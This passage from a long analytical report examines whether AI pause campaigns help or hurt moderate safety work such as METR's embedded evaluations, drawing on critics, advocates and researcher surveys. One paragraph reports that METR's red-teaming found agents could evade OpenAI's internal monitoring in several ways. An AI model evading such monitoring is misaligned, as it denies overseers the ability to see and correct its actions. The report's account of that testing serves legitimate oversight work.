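Evaluators had attracted little political attention before September. In his essay, Amodei named METR as an example of the outsiders who should work inside labs, and Johnston thinks this is probably why critics began to focus on METR.

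Their own words support him. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, called METR "Anthropic's favored 'third-party evaluator'". It objected to the pressure for mandatory evaluators, compared such evaluators to the researchers who had studied disinformation on social media, and accused METR's chief executive of supporting open borders. The group could have made its complaint, that partisan experts were about to gain power over an important technology, even if nobody had ever proposed a pause.

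Other critics wanted stronger oversight than METR could provide. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) opens by quoting Amodei's essay and argues that METR has too few staff and too many friends at Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to lab employees and that it works in the same building as some of them. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to give up the audit.

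Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives also thought existing safety groups were too close to the top labs. For example, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR responded that it takes no money from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

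These critics blamed METR for being too close to AI companies, which is nearly the opposite of the fear that evaluators will suffer because they resemble protesters. A louder PauseAI might even help METR by reminding people that METR doesn't oppose the industry, but it could not make METR look independent of Anthropic.

There was some guilt by association, though it came from warnings about extinction rather than the demand for a halt. The Foundation for Freedom Online and Curi's sources both raised ideology or effective altruism. Joe Bak-Coleman, who studies collective behaviour, opens *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) by complaining that "crank claims" about AI destroying humanity had reached the New York Times, then turns to the funding of evaluators. He finds the same people and donors behind many of the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which had just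 published a letter on how embedded evaluators should work. A reader who shares his view of extinction risk may see little difference between a moderate who fears extinction and a radical who does.

### The case that the alarm was coordinated

Wang goes further than Bak-Coleman and argues that effective altruists planned the whole push for a slowdown. As evidence, he notes that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the July statement organisational support. Guidelight's chief executive, Page Hedley, had worked at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. According to Wang, Anthropic was also among the largest contributors to both Lieu and Obernolte, who introduced their bills two days after the incident became public.

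The connections are real, and some are worth knowing about. Someone has to organise a statement with more than 1,000 signatures from rival companies, and readers might reasonably want to know who helped. If Anthropic's donations bought its preferred bills, the two legislators would have moved quickly because of the company's influence as well as the danger to the public.

But shared employers and donors show only that people know each other, not that they planned the events. Nobody in Wang's account arranged the break-in at Hugging Face, and the signatories had their own reasons to worry about it. Wang also describes the July statement as a call for the government to slow AI down, but its request was only for the tools to do so. Sympathetic coverage after Coxon's resignation doesn't show that it was coordinated, which would require evidence of an earlier message or payment.

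Even if Wang were right, that would not show whether pause campaigns help or harm moderate work. Guidelight works on standards for AI companies and Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, so a successful plot by such groups would mean that moderates had raised the alarm themselves and then drawn the backlash for it.

### What moderates had gained and lost by December

Evaluators gained the most access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company cited Amodei's commitment and the White House accord, but it had already worked with METR on reviews of its risk reports over the previous year.

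Evaluators gained more access, but the public did not learn everything they saw. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR kept the right to say where the removals affected its findings, and it used that right.

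Outside testing also changed at least one lab's practice. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found that agents could evade OpenAI's monitoring system in several ways and that the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

On September 18, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI. Their combined investment would be at least $400 million a year, almost nine times what Open Philanthropy granted for all of AI safety in 2023. Little of this money may reach the non-profits that built the field. METR refuses money from labs, and a lab that wants to avoid the controversy over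 effective altruism can hire a consultancy instead. By December, however, the attacks had not stopped METR from getting work, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both chosen it after the attacks began.

White reports that Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the British government's AI Security Institute for testing, in the same month that it promised private evaluators deep access. White does not connect the decision to campaigners, but it shows that a voluntary system gives evaluators little protection when a lab would rather not invite them.

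Amodei credited the White House with steps towards a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. The Manchester Compact was still a proposal. Burnham wanted international principles before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for one in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

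Moderates had gained almost nothing in American law. The Sanders–Casar bill had not passed, the accord was not binding, and no federal statute required labs to give evaluators access. Amodei's five principles were an outline for a bill that a future Congress might write.

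## What lab staff, machine learning researchers and policy workers say

People who work in AI safety know things that don't appear in polls or public records, such as why a lab stopped answering an evaluator's emails. Most also have a stake in the dispute, because their grants, jobs or friendships depend partly on whether pause campaigns look useful or embarrassing.

### Whether outsiders can tell the groups apart

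Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if audiences clearly distinguish the two, but he argued in 2025 that audiences would not do so in AI safety. Only a small circle of experts knows the field's arguments and history, so a protest would be the first thing many people learned about it. Opponents would then look for the campaign's worst moments and blame everyone in AI safety for them. Shared funders would make this easier.

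Leicht cites as a precedent the collapse of FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become a major donor to AI safety. He thinks the scandal badly hurt the field even though it was a small media story compared with visible protests. That comparison is doubtful, because FTX's collapse was one of the biggest business stories of 2022. Bankman-Fried had also funded safety work, which is a much closer connection than the one between a PauseAI march and an evaluator who has never dealt with the group.

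He is more convincing on how little control anyone has over a protest's image. Campaigners rallied outside Anthropic's office in March 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes AI-generated coverage that pictured a pink-haired woman screaming into a megaphone in front of a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner, an image that neither the marchers nor an evaluator can correct.

Moderates can distinguish themselves from radicals by criticising them. In the Austrian experiment, this raised support for the moderates when the radicals used disruptive tactics. Moderates can do much less about shared funders. Opponents traced grants and former employers in autumn 2026, as Leicht had expected, but used these links mainly against evaluators and effective altruists, not protesters.

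### Whether organised support looks fake

Leicht's argument that paid organising could have lost moderates the Senate vote on state AI laws depends on how legislators judge public opinion. He argues that a legislator who hears from 5,000 worried voters cares less about their votes than about the many other people who may feel the same way. Callers recruited by safety donors would not be evidence of that wider concern.

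Legislators have other ways to find out what voters think, though. Pew, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC have all found majorities worried about AI, and an opponent can't dismiss their polls as the work of PauseAI. Polls are less good at measuring whether people will act on their opinions. Leicht's argument is strongest on this point, because calls, letters and crowded meetings show strength of feeling, and organisers can produce all of them.

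He also objects that useful AI policy changes as the technology does, while people join a movement for a specific demand and may see any change to it as a betrayal. His examples are a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit of 10^25 operations on training, which would have been unworkable by 2025. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Nobody can see the risk of extinction go down, so AI campaigners would have no agreed reason to move on.

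PauseAI has dropped both of those limits and does not seem to have split over the change. Stop AI's quarrel over its message fits the prediction much better, since it ended with an alleged assault and an expulsion.

Leicht expects popular concerns about jobs, inequality or technology companies to eventually take over a safety movement. Legislators could then satisfy the movement with rules that do nothing about dangerous models. Stop AI began to talk more about jobs and surveillance after autumn 2025. This shift could hurt moderates, because the group may now be less likely to ask for useful safety rules. It could also help them, because the group sounds less like the doomsday cult that opponents describe.

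He would prefer narrow organisations that speak for a particular group, such as artists worried about copyright. His model is Encode, which combined youth advocacy with legislation against sexual images of children. He argues that such groups can support safety bills without tying anyone to a general movement against AI. But Encode's narrow public identity did not protect it. After it supported a broad statement on AI risk, the Stanford Review article that alleged a coordinated slowdown campaign in 2026 named it as one of the organisers.

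### Pressure from inside and outside

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, thinks the moderates' strategy depends on outside pressure. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she describes hearing about AI safety through effective altruism for ten years while working on other causes. People in the field avoided the public because they thought most people would not understand the issue. They avoided politicians for fear that a politician who thought they were crazy would never listen to them again. She changed course in April 2023, after the pause letter, when polls showed wide support for regulation.

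Her account shows that people in AI safety feared for their reputation before anyone had organised a pause campaign, so they can't have learned the fear from watching PauseAI do damage. The fear could still be correct, but someone who says today that protests put off politicians may be repeating an old assumption rather than speaking from experience.

Elmore takes her main example from animal welfare, where she had worked. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, welcomed an investment by the meat company Tyson Foods in a start-up growing meat from cells. At the same time, the Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media, and more radical activists were breaking into farms at night to film the animals. Elmore argues that companies make voluntary commitments when the alternative is worse for them, and that radical vegans made it easier for the "reasonable ones" to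 gain access to companies.

She predicted in 2023 that the same would happen in AI. She thought labs under enough pressure would beg evaluation groups to inspect them, so those groups would no longer have to worry about losing access to the labs' models. She also expected demands for a pause to make milder regulation seem less controversial.

The comparison with animal welfare leaves out evaluators' need for access to labs. The Good Food Institute could offer Tyson a new product to sell, whereas an evaluator might find a fault in a lab's model. The Humane League can also end a campaign in return for a concession, but PauseAI would not. Elmore's examples come from groups that kept their access, and a group that a company had shut out because of the radicals would be harder to notice.

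Evaluators did get into Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, as Elmore predicted, but the labs' leaders gave other reasons for it. Neither side is neutral, and Elmore was raising money for her own salary as a campaigner when she made the prediction.

Another part of her case is stronger. She warned that people who depend on labs for access or pay would become too friendly with them, and that the public would not understand why anyone would help build a technology to protect people from it. Three years later, METR's critics objected to its friendships with Anthropic staff. Working closely with labs thus harms moderates' reputations for reasons unrelated to protesters.

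### Why some supporters of a slowdown avoid PauseAI

Many people in AI safety would like AI development to slow down but do not support PauseAI. Some think a pause is impossible to get, and that if they ask for one and are refused, nobody will listen to their next request. Others would wait to demand a pause until the danger is more obvious, because a pause that seemed pointless could turn the public against all safety rules.

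These are good reasons for an evaluator not to demand a pause, but weaker reasons to object when someone else does. When a minister turns down PauseAI, METR has not yet asked that minister for anything, so it loses political capital only if the minister treats the two as one group. The argument about political capital therefore depends on Leicht's claim that outsiders can't tell them apart.

Embarrassment also plays a part. Street protest lacks the prestige that research and long policy reports carry in the field. Even some people who publicly support PauseAI US admit that doing so makes them feel silly. Someone who feels this way might sincerely say that protests harm the cause when they mainly know that protesting would harm their own standing among colleagues.

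Another objection is that public pressure makes labs focus on looking safe. A lab that fears bad press may choose a visible safety measure over a more useful one that outsiders wouldn't understand. OpenAI's pilot with outside assessors fits this objection, since it was narrower than the access Sam Altman had publicly promised. But a company would also have reason to narrow such a promise to protect its trade secrets, and without public attention OpenAI might not have made one.

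### What moderates learn from working with labs

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on cheap safety measures AI companies could adopt. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he argues that this kind of work improves a person's thinking. He spends much of his time trying to persuade lab employees, who know the technology well and will notice if he bluffs. He can add caveats without losing their attention, and he expects to learn from them. Campaigners are under less pressure to get the details right, because they mostly speak to people who know little about AI and must first be persuaded to take an interest.

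He also makes specific requests and can see whether a company acts on them. A campaigner who wants a treaty gets no such feedback, and in Shlegeris's view may be more easily fooled by people who only pretend to agree.

The essay is about how people think, and it does not claim that campaigners harm moderates. Shlegeris is enthusiastic about many radical projects, some of the people who run them are among his best friends, and he can imagine joining them. He attributes part of the difference between radicals and moderates to specialisation. It is mildly reassuring that he doesn't mention pause campaigns making lab employees less willing to work with him, because his work depends on them and he would have had an obvious reason to mention it if it happened regularly.

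Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that moderates had been badly wrong. In 2021, the median forecast for AGI among people at Open Philanthropy was 2050, and one of its researchers put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. Yudkowsky thinks they held these views because they sounded reasonable among their friends. Another reader answered that Shlegeris was recommending moderate strategies, which a person can adopt without holding moderate beliefs.

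Yudkowsky had also misdescribed one of the estimates in the 5% calculation, and he accepted a correction from others in the discussion. This is a small example of the advantage Shlegeris had described, since an audience at a rally probably wouldn't have caught the mistake.

Activists dispute Shlegeris's picture of them. PauseAI ran a campaign over what it said were Google DeepMind's broken promises on testing, and its organisers considered how the company's staff would react, which takes some knowledge of the company. But activists find it hard to have real conversations with people at frontier labs, and those conversations are much of what Shlegeris values. Others point out that a clever audience may be the wrong one, and that it is hard to believe people you know and like are doing something terrible. Shlegeris agrees that moderates end up too friendly to AI companies.

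This exchange affects how far readers can trust either side's testimony. Moderates know more about how labs make decisions, so they can better judge whether a protest changed anything inside one, but they are also more likely to have absorbed the labs' irritation with protesters. Campaigners are freer to criticise but often have to guess what happened inside a lab after a protest.

### How risky it is to involve the public

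Katja Grace, who studies expert opinion on AI, writes in *Live disagreements with people around me*, posted in November 2026, that she considers getting the public involved "not very dangerous". She disagrees with colleagues who fear it, and says some of them think of the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that nobody should wake.

Two of her other opinions help explain the disagreement. She thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little, and that badly designed rules will often just slow development. She also thinks that if the world stopped developing AI, the pause would probably not last very long, because people would not forget about something so valuable. Anyone who agrees with her on both points has much less to fear from a crude popular movement, since its most likely mistake would be to delay AI more than necessary.

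Leicht worries instead that a movement might win rules that neither slow dangerous development nor make it safer, and that politicians could then say they had dealt with AI. Grace's comparison between too much regulation and too little doesn't cover that case. Leicht and Grace would have to settle whether a useless law makes a good one harder to pass later or creates an agency and a habit of regulation that legislators can build on.

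The polls of autumn 2026 fit Grace's view of the public, since a surge of attention to AI barely changed what Americans thought of it. Partisanship is a more realistic danger, given the British dispute over oil licences and President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down. Elmore also saw this risk in 2023, but she imagined Trump adopting the phrase "Pause AI" and making it useless to everyone else.

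Social Change Lab thinks AI safety has involved the public too little. In *AI is on the march*, a report for the organisation, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) describe the civic response to AI as small, concentrated in rich countries and split between people who work on present harms and people who fear extinction. They estimate that civic safety initiatives receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding. That figure mainly reflects how much companies spend on AI, so it doesn't show how much money a campaign needs. Transformer quotes the report as calling most advocacy "insider-focused" and "disconnected from broader public energy".

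In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), the organisation argued that protests against AI had remained local and not yet joined up as climate protests did. As an example of success, the article wrongly credits activists who rallied around Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested after a false facial recognition match, with forcing cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology. San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, before police arrested Williams in January 2020.

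The split that Rogers and colleagues describe makes the idea of a radical flank harder to apply to AI. An advocate who works on biased algorithms may see evaluators and pause campaigners as part of the same distraction, even if their demands differ. Moderates would gain nothing from looking milder than PauseAI to someone who objects to discussing extinction at all. Social Change Lab also has a stake in this question, because it studies protest movements and has sought funding to test messages for this one.

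### Why researchers signed the pause letter

The most careful testimony from AI experts comes from people who signed the pause letter. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote *Why They're Worried* for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. The people they quoted read and approved how the paper presents them.

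Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Several thought a pause was unrealistic or even the wrong step, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University disagreed with both the request and the reasons given for it. Another signatory had not read the whole letter.

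They signed mainly to get attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, would have been happy if the letter had drawn attention to risks and proposed regulations, even if the moratorium failed. James Koppel, who was most worried about extinction, would have done a lot to persuade one more person to take the risk seriously.

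Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, said the letter gave companies "some cover" to be careful. He believed they had slowed down but admitted that nobody could know how fast they would otherwise have gone. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build AGI would let researchers get in their way.

All the signatories who answered thought AI was being developed too fast, and many sympathised with the call for a pause, though they did not expect one. Many worried more about misinformation, fraud and jobs than about extinction, so the letter brought together people from both sides of the split that Social Change Lab later described.

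Some of the "radicals" who signed the 2023 letter were moderates who thought a radical demand would be noticed. They were trying to create a positive flank effect for proposals they already favoured. This makes it harder to divide the field into a flank that shocks people and a mainstream that benefits, at least for the letter, since few people who block a lab's entrance could give the same explanation.

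Struckman and Kupiec questioned signatories within about two months of the letter, when it was clear that no lab had paused. By then, a signatory who had hoped for a pause might have preferred to remember wanting to draw attention to the issue. Only about a quarter of the people contacted contributed, and those with doubts about the letter may have been keener to explain themselves. Struckman and Kupiec also note that the paper covers only people who signed, so it contains nothing from researchers the letter put off.

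### What surveys of machine learning researchers show

Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed a much wider range of researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They answered in autumn 2023, about six months after the pause letter.

The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction, at 5%. Depending on how the question was worded, 38% to 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more. When asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower than the current rate, 27% the current rate and 38% faster. They agreed much more about safety research, which 70% thought society should give a higher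 priority.

Researchers who want more safety research do not necessarily want a slowdown. Moderates have an opportunity because most of their colleagues already support safety research. But many of those colleagues would oppose a pause, and might think less of safety research if they came to see it as the first step towards one.

An earlier survey gives some idea of whether that had happened by autumn 2023. In summer 2022, before ChatGPT and any organised pause campaign, AI Impacts found that 69% of respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Support therefore rose a lot before the pause letter and hardly changed over the next year, when the letter came out.

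These figures would have shown a collapse in researchers' support for safety work after the letter. They could hide a smaller loss, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the two surveys and may have raised support while the letter lowered it. The surveys also drew on different sets of conferences, and about 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. Neither survey included a question about whether a call for a pause had changed anyone's opinion of safety research, so they can't show whether it did.

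The results predate most of the pause protests and the AI agents that alarmed lab employees in 2026. The July statement on pacing shows that a sizeable group inside the labs now wants the means to slow down, but only people who agree with a petition sign it. Repeating the AI Impacts question about speed would show whether researchers in general have moved in the same direction.

### The people nobody asks

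The people who write about pause campaigns are mostly those who stayed in the field, and they have had years to get used to one another. People who leave a field, or never enter it, rarely write essays about why. This testimony would leave out a machine learning student who decided against safety research after seeing a protest, as well as a lab manager who quietly invited fewer outsiders.

Evaluation groups could find some of the missing people by asking candidates who turn down a job, and lab employees who turn down a collaboration, what influenced the decision, without mentioning protests. If hardly anyone brought up pause campaigns, Leicht's fear of guilt by association would look exaggerated, at least for this audience. If many did, the groups would still have to check when the reluctance began, because a manager who had been refusing access since 2022 might now blame a blockade rather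 than admit that the company never wanted its models tested.
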